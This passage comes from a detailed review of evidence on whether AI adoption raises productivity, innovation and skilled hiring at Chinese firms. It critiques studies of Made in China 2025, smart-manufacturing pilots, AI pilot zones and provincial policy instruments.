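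Some fields changed a lot between 2016 and 2022, such as machine-tool parts, which moved from the second-lowest group to the highest. Zeng and colleagues trace such changes partly to academic research. For every 100 extra AI patents that universities and other research institutions filed in a class in a year, companies filed about 6% more there over the next two years. Patents by individuals showed no such link to later company patents.

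### Should firms in unready fields wait?

Zeng and colleagues advise companies in unready fields to practise "strategic waiting", which means delaying AI investment until the technology suits what they already do. As evidence, they compare companies that recruited AI staff in 2016 or 2017 with all the others. They call the second group late adopters, although some of these companies may never have adopted AI. The interaction for revenue per worker was 0.106 among late adopters and 0.013 among early ones.

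The interaction measures how much readiness changes the return to AI, but a firm deciding whether to wait needs to know the return itself. At a readiness of 0.2, the estimates imply that one more unit of AI capability goes with about 3% lower revenue per worker at early adopters and 6% lower at late adopters. The companies that waited therefore did worse in the unready fields to which the advice to wait applies, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that waiting hurt them. Even the gap between the interactions for early and late adopters, 0.093, is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

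The regression also covers only the following year, so it would miss the later rise of a J-curve. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, find that productivity gains from AI come from AI-skilled jobs that build up the knowledge a firm acquires by using it. Their evidence is not from China, but if listed Chinese firms learn in the same way, a firm that delays using AI also delays this learning.

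Waiting could also take a very long time. Classes in the lowest group mostly stayed there between 2016 and 2022, and most of the movement was in the middle. Companies file about 70% of China's AI patents, and universities and individuals file most of the rest. If every company in a field waited, the field's score would depend on those universities and individuals.

A firm has the strongest case for waiting when it would have to pay for everything itself and could buy a finished product later. If the casting factory expects a supplier to offer a ready-made inspection model in two years, building its own now may be wasteful. Zeng and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect quick gains in an unready field, but they don't show that a firm would do better by waiting.

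### Weaker firms may have more to gain

Xu and Han (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Total Factor Productivity*, studied 3,366 A-share companies from 2015 to 2023. They grouped companies that were alike in size, age, market competition and digital infrastructure, and compared the relationship between AI adoption and TFP across the groups. This can reveal combinations of traits that a split between large and small firms would miss, but it makes it harder to tell which of the four traits matters.

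Xu and Han found that companies held back by old hardware, few intangible assets or weak staff skills gained most from AI when it relieved the bottleneck. They attribute these gains to automation. Technologically advanced companies in very competitive markets gained little. Xu and Han attribute this to diminishing returns, since these companies already had much of what AI could offer. They also found that innovation stagnated in mature firms with redundant AI.

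Xu and Han's findings don't necessarily contradict those of Zeng and colleagues, because readiness describes a technical field and Xu and Han's constraints describe a company. A foundry with poor quality control could gain a lot from AI inspection because camera makers and universities have already made it work well. Both studies would imply a gain there, but little gain for an advanced company in a field where nobody has made AI work.

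Zeng and colleagues would expect an advanced electronics maker with many competitors to get a better return from AI than companies in other fields, because its field is probably very ready for AI, while Xu and Han would expect little return. Such cases may be common, because Zeng and colleagues also find that companies in ready fields tend to have more AI already. A regression that includes readiness, the company's constraints and the interaction of each with AI could show which matters more.

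Xu and Han's result for competitive markets may also partly reflect lower prices, since TFP calculated from revenue leaves out savings that companies pass on to customers.

Yu and Sen (2024), in *An Emprical Evidence*, also find more benefit for less productive companies. They counted AI keywords in listed companies' reports from 2001 to 2021 and split the companies each year at the median TFP. In the less productive half, a higher keyword count was associated with faster TFP growth. In the more productive half, the estimate was a third as large and not statistically significant.

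The difference between the halves is only borderline significant, at about 1.8 times its standard error. The equation also has no year effects, so other changes over those two decades could influence the result.

Yu and Sen also ask whether AI helps weak companies catch up. They calculate that half of a productivity gap closes in 79 years when the regression leaves out AI and in 78 years when it includes AI. These figures are 20 times too long, because the regression uses growth over one year but the calculation divides the speed of catching up by 20. The corrected time is about four years, and including AI shortens it by less than three weeks. AI therefore made almost no difference to how fast companies caught up, even if it was associated with somewhat faster growth at the weaker ones.

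### Skills and labour-intensive production

He and Guo report nearly the opposite of Xu and Han's result on skills. In their data for 2010 to 2022, AI patents raised TFP more in companies with a strong capacity to absorb outside technology. Both results could hold if inventing AI requires different skills from using it. A company needs good engineers to turn its own AI patent into a working process, but a company short of engineers may gain most from a finished system that does part of an engineer's work.

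AI may also raise productivity more in firms with younger managers. In Cao and colleagues' data for 2003 to 2022, the estimated effect of AI words on TFP was 0.002 larger for each year younger a company's directors and executives were on average. A team ten years younger would add 0.02 to an average estimate of 0.046. But newer companies in growing industries probably have younger managers, and the regression has no firm effects to remove such differences.

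Researchers also disagree about labour-intensive production. He and Guo find larger gains at labour-intensive firms. Gao and Feng, in *AI-Driven Productivity Gains*, study listed manufacturers from 2010 to 2021 and find no significant gain in labour-intensive industries. They do find gains in capital-intensive industries (a coefficient of 0.140 on the share of AI words) and technology-intensive ones (0.106). They suggest that AI in labour-intensive industries may be only slightly better than the workers it replaces.

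Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies classify firms. Gao and Feng classify them by industry, and their labour-intensive group includes metal smelting and general machinery as well as clothing and furniture. A highly automated smelter therefore counts as labour-intensive. The studies also measure AI differently. A labour-intensive company that patents AI is unusual and may already be automating successfully, while one that only mentions AI in its report may not have started.

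### State ownership and size

To test whether results differ by ownership or size, researchers usually split the sample and run the same regression on each part. It is easy to read too much into the results. If private firms gain 5% and state firms 3%, each with a standard error of 2 points, only the gain at private firms is statistically significant. But the difference of 2 points has a standard error of about 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance. A researcher who tries ten unrelated splits also has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference where none exists.

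The main evidence on ownership comes from Gao and Feng, who estimate a coefficient of 0.186 for manufacturers outside state control and no significant gain for state-owned ones. They argue that state firms have administrative and social duties that weaken their incentive to use AI efficiently. Differences in reporting might also produce this result. If state-owned companies mention AI partly to echo government plans, their word counts measure AI use less accurately, which biases the estimate towards zero even if AI raises their productivity as much as it does in other firms.

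*Human-AI Technology Integration and Green ESG Performance* (2025) studies listed retailers and finds that AI has a larger effect on an environmental performance score at state-owned companies (a coefficient of 0.208) than at private ones (0.164), though the difference is only marginally significant. State firms could well use AI to meet official environmental targets without gaining much productivity, so this is weak evidence against Gao and Feng.

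Large retailers also improved their environmental scores more than small ones (0.231 versus 0.147). Gao and Feng infer that large firms also gain more productivity from AI, because their estimate is 0.150 in industries where a few firms hold much of the market and 0.126 in the rest. They argue that large firms can spread the cost of AI over more output. That is plausible, but they compare types of industry, not large and small firms within the same industry. Firms in concentrated industries can also more easily keep prices up when costs fall, which raises their measured TFP.

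Xu and Han's results suggest that a firm's size does not reliably predict how much it will gain unless we also know what the firm lacks. A small listed company with outdated machinery may gain more than a large one with modern equipment.

### Region and sector

Studies of regional differences mostly find larger gains where markets and infrastructure are better developed. Luo, Lei and Hou (2024), in *Impact of artificial intelligence technology innovation on total factor productivity*, use data on 30 provinces from 2003 to 2021 and find that AI patents raised TFP only where markets, finance and digital infrastructure were strong. He and Guo find larger gains for companies in regions that protect intellectual property well. In a study of listed manufacturers from 2015 to 2023, Cheng and Xu (2025) find stronger effects in eastern China, but they measure "new quality productivity", an official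 concept that overlaps with innovation, rather than TFP.

These advantages tend to occur together. Eastern provinces have more private companies, engineers and lenders as well as faster internet, so comparing regions can't show which advantage increases the gains from AI. The provincial results may still be compatible with Xu and Han's finding that gains are largest at firms with limited resources, because a constrained company in a rich province can hire a consultant or find a supplier nearby, while one in a poor province may not be able to.

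Cheng and Xu also find a stronger effect in high-tech industries, which would fit the idea of readiness. But Yu and Sen cite research by Jiang and Li that found no significant effect of AI on TFP in the pharmaceutical, computer and instrument industries from 2001 to 2017. They also cite work by Li and colleagues in which AI did not raise manufacturing productivity from 2011 to 2020, most evidently in high-tech sectors. Computers and instruments are about as close to AI as any industry, so readiness alone can't explain these results. However, much of the data predates the widespread use of machine learning.

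There is less evidence on services. Mohamad Yunus and Lai (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labour Productivity*, compared AI patents with labour productivity in China's main sectors from 2000 to 2019 and found a stronger link in manufacturing than in services. Patents and productivity both rose greatly over those years, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. Patents are also a poor measure of AI use in services because a bank, for example, can use a model to screen loans without having anything to patent.

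## Government programmes as tests of policy-driven adoption

Companies choose whether and when to adopt AI, so it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from whatever led them to adopt it using regressions on their records. A government programme could help, because it gives some firms an outside reason to adopt. China has launched many such programmes since 2015. But officials often pick firms and cities that are already doing well, and a programme that pays for AI usually pays for other things too.

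### From Internet Plus to AI Plus

The State Council, China's cabinet, published two plans in 2015. Internet Plus encouraged traditional industries to use the internet, cloud computing and big data. Made in China 2025 aimed to move manufacturing from cheap goods to advanced ones and targeted ten industries, including robotics, electric vehicles, aircraft and medicines. In the same year, the industry ministry began naming smart-manufacturing pilot projects at individual firms. The national AI plan followed in July 2017 and aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030.

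Two ministries then set up separate groups of AI pilot zones. The science ministry approved its first zone, in Beijing, in February 2019, according to the list in *Technological Transformation of Environmental Governance*. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* puts the total number of science ministry zones at 18. The industry ministry's zones concentrate on putting AI to use, and it approved the first of them in May 2019, according to *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance*.

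Officials largely stopped using the name Made in China 2025 in 2018, when the United States put tariffs on goods from the targeted industries. Support for these industries continued under other names and grew, according to Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a 2025 report for the US Chamber of Commerce.

On 26 August 2025 the State Council issued a directive on AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through science, industry, farming, services, education, health care and government. The directive sets targets of more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications. It doesn't define whose adoption counts, so a company could presumably help meet the target by buying its staff a chatbot, even if they don't use it.

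China's planning agency expects AI Plus to open a new path to higher TFP, according to Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*. The government wants large state-owned companies to lead, but many may not be ready. In a 2022 survey that Trivium China cites, only 4.5% of executives at state-owned companies said digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60% said their company was still at an early stage.

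AI Plus is now in its second year. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 plan call for carrying it out in full, but it may have less money than earlier programmes had. RAND, an American research organisation, finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local budgets tightened. The evidence on policy comes from the older programmes because listed companies have until the end of April 2027 to publish their accounts for 2026, the first full year of AI Plus.

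### What changed at firms targeted by Made in China 2025

*Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Li and Branstetter, 2024) is the most careful test of the programme on listed firms. The government never published a list of the firms it supported, and companies rarely name the programme when they disclose a subsidy. Only 109 of 285,977 subsidy records up to 2018 mention it.

In the working-paper version, Branstetter and Li (2022) searched companies' 2015 to 2018 annual reports for the phrase "Made in China 2025" and found it in the reports of 1,120 out of 3,486 companies. A manual check indicated that these companies expected to benefit from the programme. They counted a manufacturer as treated from the year in which it first used the phrase. Their main sample had 1,657 manufacturers from 2011 to 2018, of which 718 were treated and the rest formed the comparison group.

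The table shows the change at treated firms relative to the comparison group, estimated from regressions with firm and year effects. The last column uses data extended to 2021 (2020 for subsidies).

| Outcome | Change, data to 2018 | 95% confidence interval | Change, data to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation subsidies | +20% | +4% to +38% | +15% |
| All subsidies | −10% | −23% to +7% | −8% |
| R&D as a share of sales | +0.45 points | +0.14 to +0.77 | +0.77 points |
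| Sales per worker | −2.6% | −6.1% to +1.0% | −0.9% |
| TFP | +1.1% | −2.4% to +4.7% | +1.6% |
| Profit margin | +3.4 points | −3.9 to +10.6 | −2.8 points |

*Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a brief by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, suggests that the programme redirected subsidies instead of adding to them, because treated firms received more money for innovation but no more overall. These firms also spent a larger share of their revenue on R&D, which averaged 3.9% of sales across the sample. Some of that increase could be relabelling, since a company that wants an innovation subsidy has a reason to classify ordinary engineering as research.

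The productivity estimates rule out a rise of more than about 1% in sales per worker, but TFP could have risen by nearly 5% without the study detecting it. The TFP regression also holds each firm's sales constant, which hides part of any gain. If a factory sells 4% more from the same inputs, its TFP rises by 4%, but the regression would attribute 1.9 points of this to higher sales (the coefficient on sales is 0.469) and leave 2.1 points for the programme. The profit result is too imprecise to support any conclusion, because a difference of ten percentage points in margin is very large for a manufacturer.

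Before the programme, treated firms were already larger and more productive than other firms, received more subsidies and did more R&D, according to SCCEI. Their lead in patents was also growing, and firm effects do not remove that growth. Four years before they first mentioned the programme, they had about 16% fewer Chinese invention patents, relative to the comparison group, than they did one year before. Applicants for programme funds had to submit information about their intellectual property, so officials were probably choosing firms whose patenting was already rising.

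The main regression shows no significant gain in patents after firms joined. A count-data model in the appendix shows a 26% gain, but it excludes firms that never patented and has the same pre-trend problem. The patent evidence is therefore inconclusive, while the evidence on sales per worker is fairly strong.

Searching annual reports for a phrase can also misclassify firms. Branstetter and Li argue that false statements are rare because auditors review listed companies' accounts, but the evidence on AI washing makes this less certain. A company that mentioned the programme to impress investors would count as treated, and a supported company that did not mention it would count as untreated. Both errors bias the estimates towards zero. The 2024 article therefore adds a narrower group of firms that also disclosed financial support from the programme, and reaches the same overall conclusion.

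AI was also not the main focus of Made in China 2025, which supported makers of ships and tractors as well as robots. A firm could receive the programme's money without using any AI, so the study is better evidence on whether subsidies for advanced industries raise productivity than on whether AI does.

### Whether the gains came later

Four years may be too short for new production lines or research projects to pay off. Extending the data to 2021 gives them up to seven years and still shows no clear gain. However, officials had stopped promoting the programme by then, and the researchers had to assume that no more firms joined after 2018.

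Liu and Ren (2025), in *Intelligent manufacturing policy, ESG performance, and total factor productivity*, followed 2,736 listed manufacturers from 2010 to 2023 and estimated that Made in China 2025 raised TFP by about 9.6%. They counted every firm in a targeted industry as treated from 2015, whether or not it received support.

The method compares makers of electronics, cars and medicines with makers of products such as food and clothing. Its estimate of the programme's effect therefore includes the effect of anything else that favoured the targeted industries after 2015, such as growing demand for electric cars. The margin of error is also too small, because the calculation treats each firm as independent evidence. Firms in the same industry share booms and slumps, and China's securities regulator sorts manufacturers into only 31 industries.

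Two of Liu and Ren's checks give further reason for doubt. When they defined treated firms as those whose shares investors associate with the programme, the gain was 8% but only 1.65 times its standard error. When they used instrumental variables, including the number of post offices in 1984, the estimates implied that the programme had more than doubled TFP in eight years, which is unlikely for any industrial policy.

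The industry definition alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Branstetter and Li also tried it and found no clear gain in productivity. The remaining differences are the later years, the control variables and the calculation of TFP. Running both methods on the same firms would show which of these matters.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of intelligent manufacturing strategy on enterprise labor productivity*, report an even larger effect, a rise of about 17% in labour productivity at listed manufacturers in the targeted industries between 2010 and 2020. They describe their outcome as the logarithm of revenue per employee, but its average of 21.4 would mean annual revenue of about 2 billion yuan per worker, which is implausible.

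In Branstetter and Li's data on similar firms, the logarithm of sales per worker averages 13.6 (about 770,000 yuan), and the logarithm of total sales averages 21.3. Chen and colleagues therefore appear to have measured total sales. If so, their result means companies in the targeted industries grew faster, which they could have done just by hiring more people.

### Spillovers and market share

A difference-in-differences estimate also misses gains that reach the comparison group. If better robots made targeted firms 4% more productive and their customers in other industries 3% more productive, the estimate would be only 1%.

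Chinese policy aims to create spillovers of this kind. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) reviews Chinese policy documents and finds that state support concentrates on links between new industries and traditional ones. Textile mills, for example, are meant to buy new machinery, which gives the machine makers their first customers and makes the mills more competitive. In a study of Made in China 2025, the mills would be in the comparison group, so their gains could explain why the study finds no effect. But the review doesn't estimate how large such gains are, so it doesn't show that the programme had an effect.

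Spillovers can also make a programme look more effective than it is, for example if banks lend more to targeted firms and less to others. In *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small technology companies on a market for firms outside the main exchanges. After 2015, companies in targeted industries took on more bank loans than those in other industries but received no more direct subsidies. A researcher who looked only at subsidies would conclude that the programme had not reached these companies.

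Hua and colleagues' results also suggest that some of this credit was misallocated. They measured how well each firm's mix of capital and labour suited its region; a capital-intensive firm, for example, fits better where capital is plentiful. Without the programme, firms whose fit was one standard deviation better applied for about 9% more patents. In targeted industries this advantage disappeared after 2015, perhaps because easy credit made fit matter less. The effect was clear only in 2015 and 2016, so it may have come more from banks' enthusiasm for a new policy than from any lasting change.

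The programme's defenders can point to market share instead. Chinese companies have taken share from foreign ones in every targeted sector, according to Rhodium Group, and compete worldwide in electric vehicles, ships, drones and high-speed rail. The productivity studies could have understated this success, because revenue leaves out gains that firms pass on through lower prices.

But a company can also win market share because the state pays some of its costs or keeps its competitors out, and Rhodium Group describes both. China's share of the world's manufacturing output had also already grown from 14% in 2008 to 26% in 2015, the year the programme began. Rhodium Group doesn't estimate how much share Chinese firms would have gained without the programme, and it finds that local governments wasted a lot of money on duplicate projects. Gains in market share are therefore compatible with Li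 and Branstetter's result.

### Pilot factories

The smart-manufacturing pilots are closer to AI adoption than Made in China 2025 is, and the industry ministry publishes the names of participating firms. *The impact of intelligent manufacturing on labor productivity* uses 16,441 company-years from 2010 to 2020 and compares firms that joined in different years with firms outside the programme. It finds that adopting smart manufacturing significantly raised labour productivity at listed manufacturers.

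The main weakness of these programmes as tests is how firms become pilots. Applicants assess how advanced their own systems are, and officials inspect the site. Selected firms must use key technologies and industrial software that the ministry regards as secure. A firm can hardly meet these conditions unless it has already built much of its system, so pilot status is partly a reward for earlier adoption.

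This makes it hard to say when adoption began. Suppose the casting factory installs AI inspection in 2015, is 6% more productive by 2017 and becomes a pilot that year. A comparison of the years before and after 2017 would miss the 6% and instead measure the effects of later changes, such as new orders from customers who had read about the award. The earlier rise in productivity would also look like a pre-trend, even though the AI had caused it.

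Pilot status may also bring other help. Schindowski and colleagues describe Chinese industrial policy as a tournament in which winning firms gain preferential access to several state-controlled resources at once, which can include credit, land and energy. Any of these could raise labour productivity whether or not the firm's AI works. Firms that applied and narrowly lost would make a better comparison group than firms that never applied, because they had similar ambitions to the winners and probably similar systems.

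### Pilot cities

Selection is at least as serious a problem for the AI pilot zones. The science ministry's list begins with Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, and few Chinese cities are a fair comparison for Beijing or Shanghai. Most zones also began in 2019 or 2020, so the years after treatment include the pandemic, which affected software centres and manufacturing cities differently.

*Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* tests whether the industry ministry's zones increased the use of AI. It finds that pilot cities gained AI companies and industrial robots relative to other cities. The estimate for AI companies is 37 times its standard error, which is surprisingly precise for a programme that covered about a dozen cities. These cities would probably have attracted AI companies anyway, and an increase in companies that sell AI doesn't show that other local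 firms use it.

Even if valid, these estimates often measure something other than productivity. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* finds that listed companies in cities with a science-ministry zone became less prone to share-price crashes, but this doesn't show whether those companies produced more from the same inputs.

Cities that promote AI usually promote other technology as well. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Chengdu subsidised cloud computing and digital start-ups and set up public data services for small firms, according to *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025). A comparison between cities cannot separate the effects of these policies from the effect of a zone.

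Comparing neighbouring places would remove some of the differences between pilot zones and other areas. *AI as "Co-founder"* studies ChatGPT's release by matching small areas with AI activity to nearby areas without it, and finds that the active areas gained about four more new firms per quarter. Comparing firms just inside and just outside a pilot zone would be more convincing than comparing firms in Shanghai with those in a provincial city, as long as firms hadn't moved across the boundary to qualify for support.

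### Counting local AI policies

Zeng and colleagues also used local policy, taking the number of provincial AI policies in force a year earlier as their instrument for a firm's AI capability. They took the idea from Wang and Wu's study of start-ups, *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025), and argue that the policy incentives are often unexpected and therefore unrelated to local firms' performance.

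The number of policies counted depends heavily on the source. Zeng and colleagues found 1,343 in a Peking University legal database for 2016 to 2022, while Wang and Wu found 3,231 on government websites for 2011 to 2020. Wang and Wu's longer period explains only part of the gap. A simple count also gives a vague statement of support the same weight as a large cash programme.

An instrument has to change adoption noticeably, and this policy measure barely does. When it is one standard deviation higher, AI capability is only about 4% of a standard deviation higher. The coefficient is 2.3 times its standard error, which corresponds to a strength statistic of about 5.5, while economists usually want at least 10. Zeng and colleagues report a different statistic, about 8, and note that it passes a common threshold. At that threshold, however, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time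 can give them up to 15% of the time.

Both statistics probably make the instrument look stronger than it is. All firms in a province share the same policies, and mainland China has only 31 provincial-level regions. The calculation allows for correlation between one firm's errors in different years, but not between the errors of different firms in the same province. A boom in Guangdong that affected hundreds of firms would therefore count as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence.

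Zeng and colleagues take the 10- to 20-fold growth in their coefficients as a sign of larger true effects. But the negative coefficient on AI capability grew along with the positive one on the product of AI and domain AI readiness. Taken together, the new coefficients imply that AI is far more harmful than the ordinary regression suggests. Each figure below is the change in next year's revenue per worker for one more unit of AI capability:

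| Method | Readiness 0 | Average readiness | Readiness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −7% | −4% | +0.5% |
| With the policy instrument | −69% | −49% | −12% |

The results for TFP are similar, with a loss of 48% at average readiness. A moderate increase in AI hiring, equipment and mentions in annual reports is unlikely to halve a company's revenue per worker, so these figures probably reflect a problem with the instrument rather than a large true effect.

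A firm that needed a subsidy to adopt AI probably expected less from it than a firm that adopted without a subsidy. Some loss at such firms would therefore not be surprising, but they are unlikely to lose half their revenue per worker. Officials who want to raise adoption from 70% to 90% should care about these firms in particular.

A more likely explanation is that the policies affected revenue in other ways. Because their effect on AI capability is only 0.0206, the method multiplies any such side effect by almost 50. If a one-unit increase in the policy measure brought government orders that raised revenue per worker by 0.5%, the estimated effect of AI would be too high by about 27%. A side effect that lowered revenue per worker, such as subsidised hiring ahead of demand, would bias the estimate downwards just as strongly.

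Subsidies could also create a false link between readiness and the gains from AI. If the policies brought 2% more revenue per worker to firms in the readiest fields than to firms in the least ready ones, that alone would produce a coefficient of roughly 1 on the product of AI and readiness, close to the reported 1.04. This is plausible because firms in fields close to computing are the obvious candidates for AI contracts and grants.

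Zeng and colleagues checked for such side effects among firms with no AI hiring and no AI assets, but the check is imprecise. For TFP, the coefficient on the product of policies and readiness was 0.009 in this group and 0.038 among firms with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about −0.02 to 0.04, which includes both zero and 0.038. The check therefore cannot rule out that policies were linked to TFP just as strongly at firms without AI. For revenue per worker, the gap between the groups is clearer, at about twice its standard error.

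The check also misses any support reserved for firms that already have some AI. Data on which firms received each subsidy, and for what, would allow a more direct test. Listed companies disclose many of these payments, and Branstetter and Li have shown that a language model can sort them by purpose.

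## Patents, new products and the workforce

A firm can change what it makes and whom it employs years before its revenue per worker changes. Researchers therefore also relate AI to innovation, measured by patents, trademarks and product releases, and to the workers firms hire and what they pay them. These outcomes show more directly what firms did with AI, but most are imperfect measures, especially Chinese patents.

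### What patents, citations and trademarks capture

A patent application shows that a company thinks an invention is worth protecting, though the company may never use it. Citations in later patents are a better guide to a patent's value, but they take years to build up, so a patent filed in 2022 has few in data that end in 2023. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) dated AI adoption by when firms installed AI products and found that adopters later filed more patents than other firms. These patents also had more citations and more claims (the statements of what a patent protects), so the increase was probably not just in the number of filings.

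Trademarks and software copyrights are more closely tied to products than patents are, because Chinese companies commonly register them before a launch. But neither requires a technical advance, so a drinks company can, for example, register a new name for an existing tea.

Chinese patent counts also reflect government targets and subsidies. The five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 set a target of 12 patents per 10,000 people, and the country reached 15.8, according to IIPLA's *China Moves to Eliminate Patent Subsidies Amid Shift Toward Quality Over Quantity*. Subsidies often exceeded the cost of filing, so a company could profit from patenting an invention it never meant to use. Guan (2025) argues that China's patent incentives can help inventors through the costly early stages of a project but also encourage superficial or low-value filings.

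In January 2021 China's patent office ordered local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by that June and granted patents by 2025, according to China IP Law Update (2021). SLW's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* (2025) reports the fall in grants from a year earlier. The office gave no reason for it, and the end of subsidies is only one possible cause.

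Year effects also don't remove differences in subsidies between cities. Companies in a city that subsidises both AI and patents will have more of each, even if AI hasn't helped them invent anything. Trademarks may have the same problem, since a 2021 report by the US patent office examined non-market factors that increase Chinese patent and trademark filings.

### AI words and "innovation efficiency"

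*Artificial Intelligence Adoption, Innovation Efficiency, and Governance Mechanisms* (2025) asks whether AI helps listed companies get more patents from their research budgets. It covers 19,637 company-years from 2012 to 2023 and measures AI by the logarithm of one plus the number of AI terms in a company's annual report. The outcome is:

innovation efficiency = ln(patent applications + 1) ÷ ln(R&D spending + 1)

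This measure mostly reflects the number of patents, although it looks like patents per yuan. A company that spends 100 million yuan on R&D and files 10 patents scores 0.130. One that spends 200 million and files 20 scores 0.159, even though it files the same number per yuan. At least half of the company-years score zero, meaning no patent applications. That is a surprisingly large share for listed companies, so some of the zeros may be missing records.

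The coefficient on AI is 0.005. For a company with 10 patents, going from no AI words to two is associated with about one more patent. The regression has industry and year effects but no firm effects, so the association may arise because inventive companies write more about AI. The instrument is the company's use of AI words one and two years earlier, which would reflect the same inventiveness.

The study's most useful check accounts for exaggeration, because companies that overstate their AI seem to innovate less. The researchers labelled 5,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to identify sentences that describe AI in actual use. The association between AI and innovation stayed positive when they counted only these sentences. Exaggeration alone therefore doesn't explain the association, though lasting differences between companies still could.

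The study's results also show a stronger link between AI and innovation at companies with more favourable press coverage. The study scores coverage from −1 (wholly negative) to 1 (wholly positive), and the coefficient on the product of this score and AI is positive (0.006). The study concludes that media scrutiny strengthens the link, but this contradicts its own results, because the researchers treat a higher score as less pressure from the media.

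Two other studies of A-share companies find a positive link. *Artificial Intelligence Technology Application, Labor Skill Structure Optimization, and Enterprise Digital-Intelligent Innovation* (Guan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers manufacturers from 2015 to 2024 and finds that those with more AI words produced more digital inventions, but only among large firms. *A Research on the Effect of Artificial Intelligence Mergers and Acquisitions* (Wang, Zhang and Huang) finds more innovation at companies that bought AI businesses between 2012 and 2023. But such a purchase can also bring in inventors who would have filed patents anyway.

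### New products at listed companies and startups

To study new products rather than patents, Zeng and colleagues replaced productivity in their regression with the number of product trademarks a listed company applied for the following year. AI capability had no significant association with trademarks when domain AI readiness was zero, but the association grew significantly stronger as readiness rose. This interaction between capability and readiness was more significant when they held each company's mix of patents constant, so that only progress in the wider field could change the company's readiness.

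The paper presents new products as a source of the productivity gains from AI. The result is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that the companies with more trademarks were the ones whose productivity rose.

The most detailed evidence on products comes from startups. In *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, Wang and Wu followed about 1,800 Chinese startups from 2011 to 2020, about 600 making software and 1,200 making physical products. They examined whether AI mainly helps companies that test their ideas on customers. Companies using the lean startup method do this instead of following a fixed business plan. One part of the method is prototyping, which means releasing a rough version of a product early to see how customers react. Another is controlled experimentation, such as showing two versions of a web page to different users and keeping the better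 one.

Companies use what Wang and Wu call discovery-oriented AI to find out what to make. Genki Forest, a drinks company that started with tea, analysed social media with AI and learned that young people worried about sugar. It tried several low-sugar drinks before having its big success with a zero-sugar sparkling water. Companies use optimisation-oriented AI to do a known task better, such as removing noise from images.

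Wang and Wu measured both kinds of AI by searching job advertisements, news reports and the startups' posts on WeChat, China's main social media platform. They classed a text as discovery-oriented if an AI term appeared in the same sentence as a word such as "explore", and as optimisation-oriented if the term appeared with a word such as "refine". They measured lean methods from the same sources.

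For software, they counted copyright registrations, treating version 1.0 as a new product and any later version as an update. For physical products, they counted trademarks, treating a trademark as a new product if it covered at least one product class the company had not registered before.

Startups whose AI capability was one standard deviation higher registered about one more piece of software the next year (0.6 new products and 0.4 updates), compared with an average of nine. Among makers of physical products, the same difference in AI capability was associated with about 4.5 more trademarks, compared with an average of about 50.

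The benefits depended on which type of AI startups combined with which lean method. Combining discovery-oriented AI with prototyping was associated with about 0.4 more new software products, and combining optimisation-oriented AI with controlled experimentation was associated with about 0.5 more updates. The other pairings showed no significant gain, and some estimates were negative. Results for physical products were similar.

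This pattern is more convincing than the average effect because a startup that merely had more money should have gained from every pairing. Combining discovery-oriented AI with prototyping also mattered more in industries where more startups fail. These are the industries where a company has the most to learn from an early trial.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. Wang and Wu report that one standard deviation more AI goes with 1.8 more software copyrights at startups whose use of lean methods is one standard deviation above average. But 1.8 is only the coefficient on the product of AI and lean methods. Adding the coefficient on AI itself, −2.7, implies about 0.9 fewer copyrights at such a startup. More AI is associated with a gain only at startups whose use of lean methods is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average. In a footnote, Wang and Wu report a gain of 0.095 copyrights,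 or about 1% of a year's output, for a startup that raises both by one standard deviation. The estimates for the individual pairings may overstate the benefit in the same way.

Causation is also uncertain. A startup planning a new product may advertise for people to explore the market and build prototypes, so the advertisements could reflect the plan instead of helping it succeed. Wang and Wu count products a year later, but a new product takes about half a year to develop, so the plan could still have come first. They also use provincial AI policies as an instrument, but such policies may also bring other support.

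### Skills, pay and hiring

Listed companies that write more about AI employ relatively more technical staff. In Zhu and colleagues' data for 2008 to 2022, a company's first AI word is associated with about 4.6% more technical and R&D staff and 1.3% more staff overall. The number of production, sales and finance workers, whom Zhu and colleagues class as low-skilled, does not change significantly, but their share of the workforce falls by about half a percentage point.

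*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Skill Premium* (2026) uses AI patents and also finds a shift away from routine work. However, it counts sales and finance staff as non-routine, so it classes accountants as skilled, while the other study classes them as low-skilled. Across 17,825 company-years from 2012 to 2022, a company's first AI patent is associated with a pay gap between non-routine and routine workers that is about 5% larger.

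Company accounts don't show what each group earns, so the study estimates the gap:

pay gap = (company's average pay − lowest average pay at any firm in its city and industry that year) ÷ share of staff in non-routine jobs

Suppose the casting factory pays 100,000 yuan on average, the lowest-paying local competitor pays 60,000, and 40% of the factory's staff have non-routine jobs. The estimated gap is 40,000 ÷ 0.4, or 100,000 yuan. If the factory then gives everyone a 10% rise, the estimated gap grows by 25%, to 125,000 yuan, although the true gap grows by only 10%. The result may therefore partly reflect higher pay for everyone at companies with AI patents. The study's comparison of R&D staff's pay with other employees' pay is better evidence, and it also shows a larger gap at companies with more AI patents.

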